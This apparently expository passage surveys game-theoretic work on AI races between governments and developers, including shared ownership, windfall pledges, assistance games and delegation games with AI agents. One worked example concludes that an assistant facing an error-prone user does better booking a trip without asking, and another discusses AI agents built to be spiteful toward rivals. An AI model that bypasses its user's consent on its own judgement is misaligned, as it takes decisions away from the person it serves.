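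In an earlier experiment, Diana Mutz and Eunji Kim found that Americans supported trade policies that created American jobs whether the trading partner gained or lost jobs, except for people who saw trade as zero-sum. *Motivations for choice the salience of relative gains in international politics* reports that concern for relative gains varies with a person's beliefs, the opponent and the situation. These findings are about individuals' attitudes, mostly toward trade, and officials who deal with military technology may well be less generous. Still, they are evidence against the idea that concern for relative gains is a fixed feature of how people think about other countries.

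### Prisoner's dilemma or trust problem

Much of the debate over an AI race between the United States and China is about whether the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that they face a "trust dilemma" instead, which is another name for a coordination game.

Katzke and Futerman start from two assumptions that advocates of racing make. One is that superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human abilities, would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The other is that states understand this and put their own survival first. They argue that a race would then be extremely dangerous even for the state in the lead:

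- Its rival might attack before the project was finished, since allowing it to succeed would mean being at its mercy.
- A system able to defeat a great power would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it.
- The few people in charge of the system would have enough power to overthrow democracy at home.

Both states would therefore prefer that nobody build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with a payoff of 10 each for mutual restraint and 1 each for a race. A state that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table has the 2 and the 0 the wrong way round, which contradicts the text.)

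With these numbers, a selfish state should hold back if it is more than 11 percent confident that its rival will. With k = 1, it needs to be more than 33 percent confident, and with k above 4 (a concern weight below −0.8), it races however confident it is. Mutual restraint can survive considerable hostility in this example, but only because it is worth five times as much as racing alone.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be enough even if it were far from perfect. They acknowledge that inspections often fail because they reveal too much about a state's other weapons. But they expect a superintelligence project to need enormous data centres that outsiders could observe, and to be fairly easy to separate from civilian AI. In their view, a lack of political will is a bigger obstacle than technology.

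The states Katzke and Futerman describe consider a rival's victory as bad as human extinction, but their preferences are still independent, because what they fear is being at the rival's mercy. In one example, this view of defeat leads to racing. The United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control, but that there is a 20 percent chance China will build it if the United States does not. If defeat is as bad as extinction, the United States builds it.

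The result in this example depends heavily on how bad defeat is. If a Chinese project carried the same 10 percent risk of losing control, holding back would mean a 2 percent chance of extinction and an 18 percent chance of defeat. A government that considered only these threats would then hold back if it judged defeat to be less than about 44 percent as bad as extinction.

Katzke and Futerman also assume that states want security rather than domination. A state that valued ruling the world at more than 10 would race when the other state did not. If both states had this preference, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, even if neither wished the other harm.

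According to Roussel and colleagues, Young (2025) also calls the race a trust dilemma, because racing increases the risks of war and loss of control. In *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the winner would get a decisive advantage at all. In a later paper with Rendall, they mention the argument that espionage could make any lead short-lived. A rival's success would then harm the loser less. In the RAND example with a shared cost of 1, reducing the gap between first and second place from 8 to 4 would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game.

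*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, begins with a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation would bring the United States and China the most economic growth, but in equilibrium they sabotage each other. Root then adds AI-enabled "wonder weapons", repeated play and preemptive strikes, and each makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds the growing risks of misuse, misaligned AI and proliferation. In this account, a rival's success matters for material reasons, namely growth and weapons, so the prisoner's dilemma doesn't depend on spite.

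Katzke and Futerman treat a rival's victory as a catastrophe, yet they predict a trust problem rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham and colleagues give the loser a positive payoff and find that either game is possible. They disagree mainly about how large the shared danger is compared with the gain from racing alone.

Governments must also believe in the danger for it to affect what they do. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they have no experience of it. A government that dismisses it may see only the advantages of racing, and a rival that knows this has little reason to hold back either.

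### Official statements as evidence

Official statements are weak evidence of how governments value each other's success. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's claim, which *The New York Times* reported in September 2026, that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" This means only that first place is very valuable, which a president with no ill will towards China could believe.

Friendly statements are no easier to interpret. In the RAND example with a shared cost of 3, a selfish country that has already decided to race gets 4.6 if its rival holds back and 3 if its rival races, so it has a reason to call for joint guardrails even if it intends to ignore them. A spiteful country has a stronger reason, because it also values the lead it would gain.

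Promises of human control have a similar weakness. Several nations have recently promised to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would comply. Automated launch decisions might appeal to a weaker state that was losing ground, and the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent. Katzke and Futerman also consider a public promise a relatively weak commitment, because a government that breaks it mainly risks its credibility.

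Actions that require a sacrifice would be better evidence. A government that opened its largest data centres to inspectors would give up some secrecy, which it would be unlikely to do if it planned to cheat. Its motive could still be either goodwill or fear of a shared disaster. To learn more about its motives, it would help to know whether it objects when its rival benefits from AI in ways that have no military use, such as new medicines. A government should object to these benefits if it is spiteful, but not if it is only frightened. This test may be hard to apply because general-purpose AI often has both civilian and military uses.

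Statements can still affect a race by changing what the other side expects. Katzke and Futerman point out that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and that this gives China and Russia a clear reason to worry about their security. In a trust problem, such worries can be enough to start a race that neither side wanted. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and urge the United States not to provoke it into doing so.

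## Developers: shared ownership, profit sharing and stated missions

AI companies can run very large risks even if they have independent preferences and fear a disaster far more than they want to win. Polborn (2025) shows this in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, using a game in which each developer chooses how loosely to restrict its own AI. Looser restrictions make the AI more competitive, but past some unknown threshold they cause a disaster that destroys every developer, so the danger depends only on the least cautious developer.

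If there is no disaster, one developer wins a prize. With two developers whose AIs have strengths x₁ and x₂, the first wins with probability

x₁^α/(x₁^α + x₂^α)

The number α measures how decisive an advantage is. Winning is worth π, losing is worth 0 and a disaster is worth −1.

In equilibrium, all the developers choose the same level of restriction, even if they value winning differently. A developer that is more careful than its rivals lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it has no reason not to match them. The developer that values winning most therefore determines how much risk everyone faces.

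In Polborn's numerical example, the chance of disaster rises in proportion to looseness. With n developers, the odds of disaster in the safest equilibrium are απ(n − 1)/(n(n + π)) to 1. If π = 0.1, so that a disaster is ten times as bad as winning is good, the formula gives the following risks.

| Number of developers | α = 3 | α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6% | 39% |
| 5 | 4% | 32% |
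| 10 | 3% | 21% |

When α = 30, a developer whose AI is 5 percent stronger than its only rival's wins 81 percent of the time, so each has a strong incentive to take slightly more risk. A single developer would have no such incentive. Risk is worst with two developers because a slight advantage is less likely to decide the winner when there are more rivals. It is also always an equilibrium for every developer to be completely reckless, since none can reduce the danger alone.

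*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a later paper that Polborn co-wrote, reaches a different conclusion about the number of firms. It assumes that firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes into speed, and AGI is more likely to be disastrous when it arrives. The earlier model has no such pool, and the only drawback of loosening restrictions is the added risk. Whether a merger between AI developers would make a race safer therefore depends on which model is closer to the truth, and the later model seems more realistic about computing power.

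Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that, above a certain number of firms, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Suppose a firm expects a payoff of −5 if it builds AGI and −8 if a rival does. It would prefer that nobody build AGI, but would rather build it than let a rival do so. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, suggests that this may explain why some AI leaders warn about the technology while investing billions in it. Such leaders might also call for regulation out of self-interest, because common rules would reduce the pressure on their own firms to race. Their calls for restraint are therefore weak evidence that they care about their rivals or the public.

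Safety research alone may not end a race between such firms either. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the danger grows linearly with how far capability exceeds safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI capabilities can.

### What a share in a rival changes

Owning part of a rival can give a firm a reason to want that rival to do well. If the firm holds a silent share s, meaning a share of the profits without control, it maximises its own profit plus s times the rival's. This is the formula for altruism with weight w = s on the rival's profit.

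Owning a share of a rival's profit changes a firm's material payoff but leaves its preferences independent. While it holds the shares, the firm makes the same choices about profit as an altruistic firm would. If it sold them, it would stop caring about the rival's profit, whereas an altruistic firm would still care.

Suppose two firms sell the same product at no cost and the price is 1 − Q, where Q is their total output. If firm 1 produces slightly more, its own profit changes at the rate 1 − 2q₁ − q₂, while its rival's profit falls at the rate q₂ because the price drops. Firm 1 therefore stops expanding when 1 − 2q₁ − q₂ = w·q₂. If both firms have the same weight, each produces

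q = 1/(3 + w)

| Weight on the rival's profit | Output of each firm | Price | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.111 |
| 0.2 | 0.313 | 0.375 | 0.117 |
| 0.5 | 0.286 | 0.429 | 0.122 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.125 |

Total output falls from 2/3 at w = 0 to 1/2 at w = 1, the monopoly level, which benefits the firms at their customers' expense.

The effect is smaller if only one firm owns shares in the other. With s = 0.2, the owner cuts its output to 0.286, but its rival expands to 0.357, so the total falls only to 0.643. The owner earns 0.128, counting its share of the rival's profit. It would have earned 0.133 if it had ignored its shares when choosing its output and its rival had known this. A firm can therefore gain by convincing its rival that it will ignore its shares, much as a firm's owners can gain by choosing an aggressive manager.

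One-sided ownership works even less well in Polborn's race. With π = 0.1 and α = 30, two developers face a 42 percent risk of disaster. If each had a claim on 20 percent of the other's winnings, the risk would fall to 36 percent, and with 50 percent it would fall to 26 percent. If only one developer had such a claim, the risk would still be 42 percent, because the other would be as reckless as before and the first would have no reason to fall behind it.

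### What full sharing would do to a race

Economists often compare competing firms with firms that maximise their joint profit, as each firm would if w were 1. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, makes this comparison for three AI labs. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Labs that arrive earlier have better odds of a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three stand to gain.

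In the model, racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to about 4 percent. The delay helps because safety knowledge accumulates, and a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two thirds.

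Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, not from the model's predictions, and chooses the intensity of the contest so that the labs race at that speed. The 69 months also depend on these assumptions.

Unlike a selfish lab, a lab with w = 1 wouldn't mind which lab won the prize, and it would count the danger that its speed creates for the other labs. Gan estimates how much each difference matters by removing them one at a time. If the risk at full speed is 75 percent, removing the contest for the prize first closes over 90 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. The share depends on the order of removal, and the average over both orders is 65 percent. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, the two figures are 69 and 44 percent. The contest is important in every case, so sharing the prize could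 make a race much safer even if no lab cared about the others' survival.

Bueno de Mesquita's group and Gan differ on how much one firm can achieve alone. UChicago Harris reports that rivals should slow down if one company convincingly commits to caution, which could leave every firm better off. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only partway, and one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds all three labs.

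Sharing profits can, in some cases, lead firms to deploy AI sooner. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each decide whether to deploy an AI system now or test it first. Deploying first brings a larger market share, which can cause a race to the bottom. But if the two systems have the same flaws and private testing is unreliable, each firm would like the other to deploy first and reveal whether the technology is safe. Joint profit can then be highest if both deploy immediately, so firms that shared profits would deploy in cases where competing firms would wait.

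Joint profit also leaves out gains and losses to most of the public. Choi and colleagues show that a monopolist deploys at the best time for society only when the ratio of the harm it isn't liable for to the harm it is liable for equals the ratio of consumers' benefit to its profit. If a disaster would cost the firm 1 and everyone else 99, consumers would have to gain 99 times as much as the firm from a safe product for this condition to hold. Two developers could therefore care fully about each other's profits and still take more risk than is best for society.

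### The dispute over common ownership

Most research on shared ownership concerns common ownership, in which outside investors, usually large asset managers, own shares in several competing firms. An investor with 5 percent of each of two rivals gains nothing when one takes a dollar of profit from the other, so it would like both firms to act as if w were 1. It is much less clear whether the firms' managers take notice of an investor with 5 percent.

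The best-known evidence that common ownership weakens competition comes from US airlines. In *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu found that fares rose on routes where the competing airlines' shareholders came to overlap more. They estimated that common ownership raised fares on the average route by 3 to 7 percent. Some of their evidence came from a merger between two asset managers, BlackRock and Barclays Global Investors, which changed who owned the airlines for reasons that had little to do with fares.

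Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone repeated the analysis in 2022 and disputed its conclusion. The original measure of common ownership combines investors' stakes with the airlines' market shares, and they traced the correlation with fares to the market shares. Market shares and fares can move together for other reasons, such as a change in demand, so the correlation does not necessarily show that common owners softened competition. Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson studied breakfast cereals and found that prices were more consistent with firms maximising their own profits than with firms serving their common owners' interests.

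This criticism seems serious enough that nobody should assume common owners soften competition between AI developers. Direct stakes differ in that a competitor with shares in its rival can take them into account in its own business decisions, whereas an asset manager has to influence an airline's managers before its portfolio can affect fares.

### Who owned Anthropic in late 2026

Anthropic had to disclose such stakes when it went public in November 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, reports from the final prospectus that Amazon would hold 14.6 percent and Google 13.4 percent. Both companies sell AI models that compete with Anthropic's. Anthropic (2026) confirmed the next day that it had closed the offering and a private sale of shares to other companies.

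In the private sale, seven companies agreed to buy $26 billion of stock, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Google and the chipmaker Nvidia each committed $10 billion, and the other buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners. Microsoft reported in October 2025 that it owned about 27 percent of OpenAI. If it has kept those shares, it is a common owner of two leading AI developers.

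These stakes bring money but little power:

- **Profits.** EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) explains that the investors' Class N shares have the same economic rights as ordinary shares, including dividends.
- **Votes.** Class N shares generally carry no vote, although Technopolis News notes that they become ordinary voting shares once the owner sells them. A company that Anthropic's seven co-founders organised has 50.1 percent of the votes through a single special share.
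- **Limits on growth.** Amazon also holds notes that could raise its stake to 23.6 percent. Lichtenberg reports that it can convert them only while its stake is at or below 12 percent, a limit that Amazon chose not to waive for the offering.

Google and Amazon have other reasons to want Anthropic to do well. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121 billion with Google by 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. About 44 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud companies' marketplaces, which keep a fee. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, adds that Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic conditional on revenue targets.

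The fixed payments matter less for competition than their size suggests, because Google receives the same amount however well Anthropic does, as long as Anthropic can pay. Fees and shares can affect how hard Google competes for a particular customer, because their value to Google depends on how much Anthropic sells or earns.

Even so, the incentive from the shares is weak. If Google took a contract worth $100 million in profit from Anthropic, its stake would lose about $13 million, leaving Google about $87 million better off. In the duopoly described above, a one-sided stake of 13.4 percent lowers total output by only about 2 percent. Such a stake would not reduce the risk in Polborn's race, because Google's shares give Anthropic no reason to care about Google.

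The relationship also gives the cloud companies opportunities to harm Anthropic. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the companies may put their own computing needs, or those of other developers they have invested in, ahead of Anthropic's, and that they may learn things that help their competing products. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such deals when she led the US Federal Trade Commission, told the news site Axios that the companies' stakes create deep conflicts of interest. None of this shows how Google or Amazon has behaved. To find out, researchers would need to check, for example, whether Google prices its Gemini models less aggressively where Anthropic is the main competitor.

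Anthropic also uses ownership to discourage its staff from helping competitors. Rijo describes a class of voting stock that employees lose if they join a competitor. This gives them a financial reason to stay, but no reason to want other developers to succeed or fail.

### Pledging the winnings to good causes

Developers could also link their fortunes deliberately. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which AI companies promise in advance to donate much of any extremely large profits to good causes. The winner of a race would then gain less relative to the losers.

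*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds such a pledge to the Armstrong race model. Let τ be the share of the prize that the winner donates, and d how bad a firm considers the donation, on a scale where 0 is as good as winning the money itself and 1 is as bad as a disaster. The pledge changes enmity from e to

e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd)

For two firms that know each other's capabilities, with μ = 1 and e = 1, the risk of disaster changes as follows.

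| Share of the prize pledged | Firms value the donations highly (d = 0.2) | Firms value them little (d = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | 67% |
| 10% | 64% | 66% |
| 50% | 45% | 60% |
| 90% | 12% | 31% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

Small pledges have little effect, but firms might agree to large ones. Without a pledge, each of these firms has an even chance of winning and the winner's AI is safe a third of the time, so each firm's expected payoff is about 0.17. If both pledge everything, neither has a reason to cut corners on safety, and each gets 1 − d for certain. Each therefore prefers the full pledge as long as d is below about 0.83.

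A firm that already knows it is ahead might still sign a pledge. If its lead would otherwise allow a safety level of only 0.5, and d = 0.2, a pledge of 56 percent would let it be completely safe and raise its expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.89. But a leader that can already be completely safe would gain nothing from a pledge, and may refuse.

The result depends on the firms already placing some value on the good causes. If d = 1, a donation is worth nothing to either firm, and the formula leaves enmity at e for any pledge below 100 percent. Two purely profit-seeking firms in a winner-take-all race would compete just as recklessly for a smaller prize. The clause works by changing the firms' payoffs so that both get something they value whoever wins.

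Paying the losing firm would reduce the risk of disaster even if neither firm cared about the public. If the winner gave a third of the prize to its rival, enmity would fall from 1 to 0.5 and the risk from 67 to 42 percent. Competition authorities would probably object, because rivals that share profits have a reason to raise prices, as in the duopoly. Donating the money instead would avoid this problem.

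The model assumes that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs and that the winner then honours it, but enforcement is difficult. O'Keefe and colleagues warned that a company with such a windfall might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. The model also treats the prize as something the winner can divide, such as money or market share. A developer that wants to be remembered for building the first AGI would keep that recognition however much it donated.

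Labs could weaken the contest by sharing discoveries instead of money. In Gan's model, if every lab published its findings about capabilities immediately, no lab could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. This changes payoffs too. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private, and foreign competitors can read what they publish.

### A promise to help a rival

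In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. The charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger, and left the details to later agreements.

Such a promise could make a race safer if the leader believed it. Suppose a developer in the Armstrong model is 0.1 ahead of the runner-up and 0.5 ahead of the third team, with an enmity of 1 and all capabilities public. The leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.1 and still win. If the runner-up withdraws, that limit rises to 0.5, even before the leader receives any help.

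But the promise alone doesn't change a company's preferences, and it changes payoffs only by making it embarrassing to break. A company that wants AGI to be safe, whoever builds it, would already have a reason to help a careful rival. If it mainly wants to win, it could decide that its rival's values were not good enough, since the charter names no outside judge. Developers that distrust each other's approach to safety would be especially likely to decide this, and they most need a way to stop racing.

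A believable promise to help whichever rival first looks close to success might also give developers a stronger reason to get there first or to exaggerate their progress. A developer could reduce this temptation by setting strict safety conditions for its help and letting somebody outside the company decide whether a rival has met them.

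## AI systems that act for someone else

Users usually want an AI system to care about what they want, so its designers try to make its preferences depend on the user's. The goodwill or spite of companies and governments, by contrast, is not designed. Economists call whoever acts for someone else an agent, and the person or organisation they act for the principal.

An ideal agent would have no material payoff of its own and would value every outcome exactly as its principal does. If two such agents worked for selfish rivals, each would therefore be indifferent to the payoff of the other's principal.

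### Learning what the principal wants

In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell described a person and a machine as players in what researchers now call an assistance game. Both players get the same payoff, which depends on what the person wants. The person knows what they want, but the machine starts with a range of possibilities and narrows them down by watching what the person does. If it learns that the person wants coffee, it tries to get coffee for them, not for itself.

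Suppose an AI assistant is deciding whether to book a trip. It thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the trip is worth $100 to the user and a 40 percent chance that it would leave the user $80 worse off. Booking without asking is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 80 = $28 on average. If the assistant asks first, the user accepts only a trip worth having, so asking is worth an average of $60 minus the cost of the interruption. If the interruption cost the user $5, an assistant that was 98 percent sure the trip was worth $100 would book without asking, because booking would be worth $96.40 on average and asking would be worth $93.

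The assistant asks because it is uncertain, so it needs no separate rule requiring it to obey. In 2017 the same four researchers used this kind of reasoning to show why an uncertain machine might let a person switch it off. But the argument depends on how good the person's judgement is. If the user gave the wrong answer 40 percent of the time, asking would be worth only about $23, and the assistant would do better to book the trip without asking.

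The assistance game also assumes that the machine's payoff is the same as the person's, which designers are trying to achieve but don't yet know how to guarantee. The possibilities the machine considers from the start must include the person's true preferences, and the machine must know how behaviour reveals them. For example, someone who always buys the cheapest flight may be frugal, or may not have noticed the other flights.

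The basic game includes only one person, so it can't be used to predict what happens when an assistant deals with somebody else's assistant.

### Two games at once

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies several principals who each leave all the decisions to an agent. A delegation game consists of two games with the same actions, one with the agents' payoffs and the other with the principals'.

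In one example, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn and a beachfront road. The cars' payoffs depend on speed and comfort, and their passengers' payoffs differ somewhat from the cars'. The table lists the payoff for the first car, or its passenger, first.

| First car | Second car | Cars' payoffs | Passengers' payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autobahn | Autobahn | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Autobahn | Beachfront | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
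| Beachfront | Autobahn | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Beachfront | Beachfront | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Each car does better on the autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it and cause congestion. The passengers get 2 and 3. Both would have been happiest if the first car had taken the beachfront road, which would have given them 4 and 6.

Sourbut and colleagues distinguish problems of control, where an agent doesn't do what its principal wants, from problems of cooperation, where agents work badly together. This example has both. If the cars cooperated perfectly, they would take different roads and get 8 in total instead of 6. The cars' payoffs would be the same whichever car took which road, but the passengers would get 10 in total under one assignment and only 6 under the other. If each car instead adopted its own passenger's payoffs, the first car would never do worse by taking the beachfront road and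 the second would never do worse by taking the autobahn, so better control would probably be enough here.

To separate these problems in any game, Sourbut and colleagues define four measures, each between 0 and 1:

- **Individual alignment** is how similar an agent's preferences are to its principal's. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are opposite.
- **Individual capability** is how close an agent comes to its best possible response to what the others do.
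- **Collective alignment** is how close the agents' preferences are to a preference for the largest total payoff. It is 1 only if all the agents want the same thing.
- **Collective capability** is how far the agents get from their worst equilibrium towards the largest total they could achieve.

Utilities have no natural zero or unit, so the researchers shift and rescale them before comparing them. For the cars, they subtract the midpoint of each player's payoffs and then divide by the largest absolute value that remains. The first car's payoffs, in the order of the table, become 0, 1, −1/3 and −1, and its passenger's become −1, 0, 1 and 0. The largest difference between corresponding entries is 4/3. Subtracting half of it from 1 gives an individual alignment of 1/3. The same calculation gives 5/6 for the second car.

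The cars' collective alignment is 1/3. The same method gives 5/8 for the passengers, so they are more closely aligned with one another than their cars are.

Rescaling ignores how much each principal has at stake. Suppose one assistant scores its user's interests from 0 to 100 and another scores its user's from 0 to 10. If they maximise their combined score, they will favour the first user in almost every conflict, even if the second has more to lose. Sourbut and colleagues prove that perfectly aligned and capable agents reach an outcome that cannot be improved for every principal at once. But that outcome may not give the principals the largest total benefit unless the agents' scales match the principals' stakes.

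### Why perfect control isn't enough

Perfect control means that each agent has exactly its principal's preferences and pursues them without mistakes. The outcome can still be almost as bad as possible. Suppose two principals face a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each 0.95, mutual defection gives each 0.05, and a lone defector gets 1 while the other gets 0. Perfectly controlled agents both defect, so each principal gets 0.05 instead of 0.95, a loss of 90 percent of the difference between the best and worst payoffs. With other payoffs, the loss can be arbitrarily close to 100 percent.

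This example is unsurprising, because the principals would have had the same problem if they had played the game themselves. More surprisingly, agents can fail even when they want almost the same thing. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two AI agents that each supply part of a service. Each picks a quality level from 0 to 7, and the quality of the service is the lower of the two levels. Both agents receive a payoff equal to that quality. The agent that chose the lower level also gets a bonus of 4, which the two share if they chose the same level.

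If both choose 7, each gets 9, but an agent that drops to 6 while the other stays at 7 gets 10. If both choose 6, an agent gains by dropping to 5, and the same incentive applies at each level above 0. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0. With more quality levels, the agents' preferences can be arbitrarily close to a preference for good service without changing this result. Sourbut and colleagues use this game, the traveller's dilemma, to show that near-perfect collective alignment combined with perfect control can still lead to an almost total loss.

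Some concern for the other agent would help. Undercutting by one level raises an agent's payoff by 1 and lowers the other's by 3, so an agent with a concern weight above 1/3 would not undercut. Two such agents could sustain any common quality level, but they could still get stuck at 0, since neither can improve the service alone.

Sourbut and colleagues also prove a general limit on how much the principals can lose, which adds together the effects of misaligned agents, agents' mistakes, their failure to cooperate, and any mismatch between the agents' scales and the principals' stakes. Collective alignment among the principals separately limits how far the best available outcome can fall short of every principal getting their favourite.

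The researchers tested these results on random games with about ten outcomes, holding three of the measures at 0.9 while varying the fourth. The principals' average welfare rose as each measure increased. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attribute to the ease of coordinating in small games. The pattern held in games with up to a thousand outcomes, though the proven limit became less informative.

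A second experiment tested how well the measures can be estimated from a limited number of observations. Alignment was much easier to estimate than capability, because it requires only the two sets of payoffs. Estimating capability requires knowing what the agents could have achieved and seeing them act both alone and together. Someone who tested each company's AI agent separately could therefore miss the danger. Random games are a poor guide to which of these failures is most likely in practice, because real markets and races have particular structures.

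### Why a selfish owner may want a spiteful agent

Delegation games take the agents as given, but a principal that can choose its agent may deliberately pick one with preferences that differ from its own. Economists discovered this in the 1980s while studying companies whose owners hire managers. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, Fershtman and Judd (1987) showed that if each manager knows how the others are paid, owners who care only about profit will almost never tell their managers to maximise it. John Vickers published a similar analysis in 1985. In both models, owners reward managers for a mixture of profits and sales.

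Miller and Pazgal (2002), in *Relative Performance as a Strategic Commitment Mechanism*, consider managers who care about the rival firm's profit. Their model applies equally well to two firms that leave their production decisions to AI agents. Take the earlier duopoly, with a price of 1 − Q and no production costs. If the rival produces q₂, an agent with concern weight w₁ produces

q₁ = (1 − (1 + w₁)q₂)/2

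With two selfish agents, each firm earns 1/9, as before. If the first agent has a weight of −1, it is spiteful and aims only to increase its lead over its rival. In that case q₂ drops out of the formula, and the agent produces 1/2 whatever the rival does. The rival's selfish agent anticipates this and cuts its output to 1/4. The price is then 1/4, so the first agent's selfish owner earns 1/8, which is more than the 1/9 from using a selfish agent.

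The rival can do the same, which produces the following results.

| Agents' weights | Outputs | Price | Owners' profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1/3 and 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 and 1/9 |
| −1 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 and 1/16 |
| −1/3 and −1/3 | 3/8 and 3/8 | 1/4 | 3/32 and 3/32 |
| −1 and −1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0 | 0 and 0 |

If the owners can choose only between 0 (a selfish agent) and −1 (a spiteful one), each wants to be the only one with a spiteful agent. An owner whose rival has a spiteful agent does better with a selfish one, earning 1/16 instead of 0. Game theorists call this a game of chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

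Now suppose the owners can choose any weight. The first owner knows that the rival's agent will respond with q₂ = (1 − (1 + w₂)q₁)/2. Substituting this into the first firm's profit gives

½q₁(1 − (1 − w₂)q₁)

The first owner's profit is largest when q₁ = 1/(2(1 − w₂)). If w₂ = −1/3, the best output is 3/8, which is what an agent with a weight of −1/3 will produce. So when both agents have this weight, neither owner can gain by changing its agent. Each owner earns 3/32, or about 0.094, compared with about 0.111 if both agents were selfish.

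This is the only equilibrium in which both owners choose the same weight, but Miller and Pazgal found a range of others. At one extreme, one owner picks −1 and the other picks 0. Total output is 3/4 in all of these equilibria, so the owners together earn less than they would with two selfish agents, and their customers pay less.

### When a spiteful agent pays

As in Klumpp and Mialon's contest, spite helps the agent's owner only if the rival knows about it and backs down. If the rival wrongly believed the agent was selfish, it would produce 1/3. The spiteful agent would still produce 1/2, so the price would fall to 1/6 and the owner would earn only 1/12.

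The agent's goals must also be hard to change. Once the rival has cut its output to 1/4, the owner would gain by secretly switching to a selfish agent, which would produce 3/8 and raise the owner's profit from 0.125 to about 0.141. A rival that expects this switch has no reason to cut its output. Fershtman and Judd defend their model by arguing that companies rarely alter managers' contracts and that managers learn each other's incentives by competing repeatedly. Software may be easier to inspect than a manager's character, but it is also easier to change, so a company that wanted to commit itself through an AI agent would probably need some outside check on updates.

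The incentives owners choose for managers also depend on the kind of competition. Fershtman and Judd found that owners want less aggressive managers when firms sell somewhat different products and compete on price, because a manager who sets a high price encourages the rival to raise its price too. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, likewise found that delegation makes competition over quantities fiercer and competition over prices more like collusion.

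For example, suppose each firm sells 1 − p₁ + p₂/2, where p₁ is its own price and p₂ is its rival's, and production again costs nothing. With selfish agents, each firm charges 0.67 and earns 0.444. If the owners choose their agents' weights freely, there is an equilibrium in which each picks +1/3. Each firm then charges 0.75 and earns 0.469. Here selfish owners give their agents some concern for the rival, which raises both firms' profits at the customers' expense.

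In the RAND race between two countries, a spiteful agent would be useless to a selfish government, because the rival's best response to acceleration is always to accelerate. With a shared cost of 3, a visibly spiteful agent would guarantee that each country gets 3, when both could possibly have got 6. A visibly altruistic agent could help. If its concern weight were above 1, it would never accelerate, even against a rival that did. A selfish rival that knew this would also hold back, because it loses 1.4 by accelerating alone, and each country would get 6.

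This works only if the shared danger is large enough. If that danger were only 1, the rival would gain 0.6 by racing against the altruistic agent, and the government that appointed the agent would get 3.4.

### Which preferences survive selection

An agent's preferences can spread without anyone choosing them strategically. If users keep the AI agents that earn the most and drop the others, the preferences of the successful agents will become more common. Economists have studied this process since Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari's work in 1992, usually with models in which preferences guide behaviour and material payoffs determine which preferences spread. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) reviews this research. Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel showed in 2007 that preferences that differ from material payoffs generally give some commitment advantage,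 as the spiteful agent's preferences do in the duopoly.

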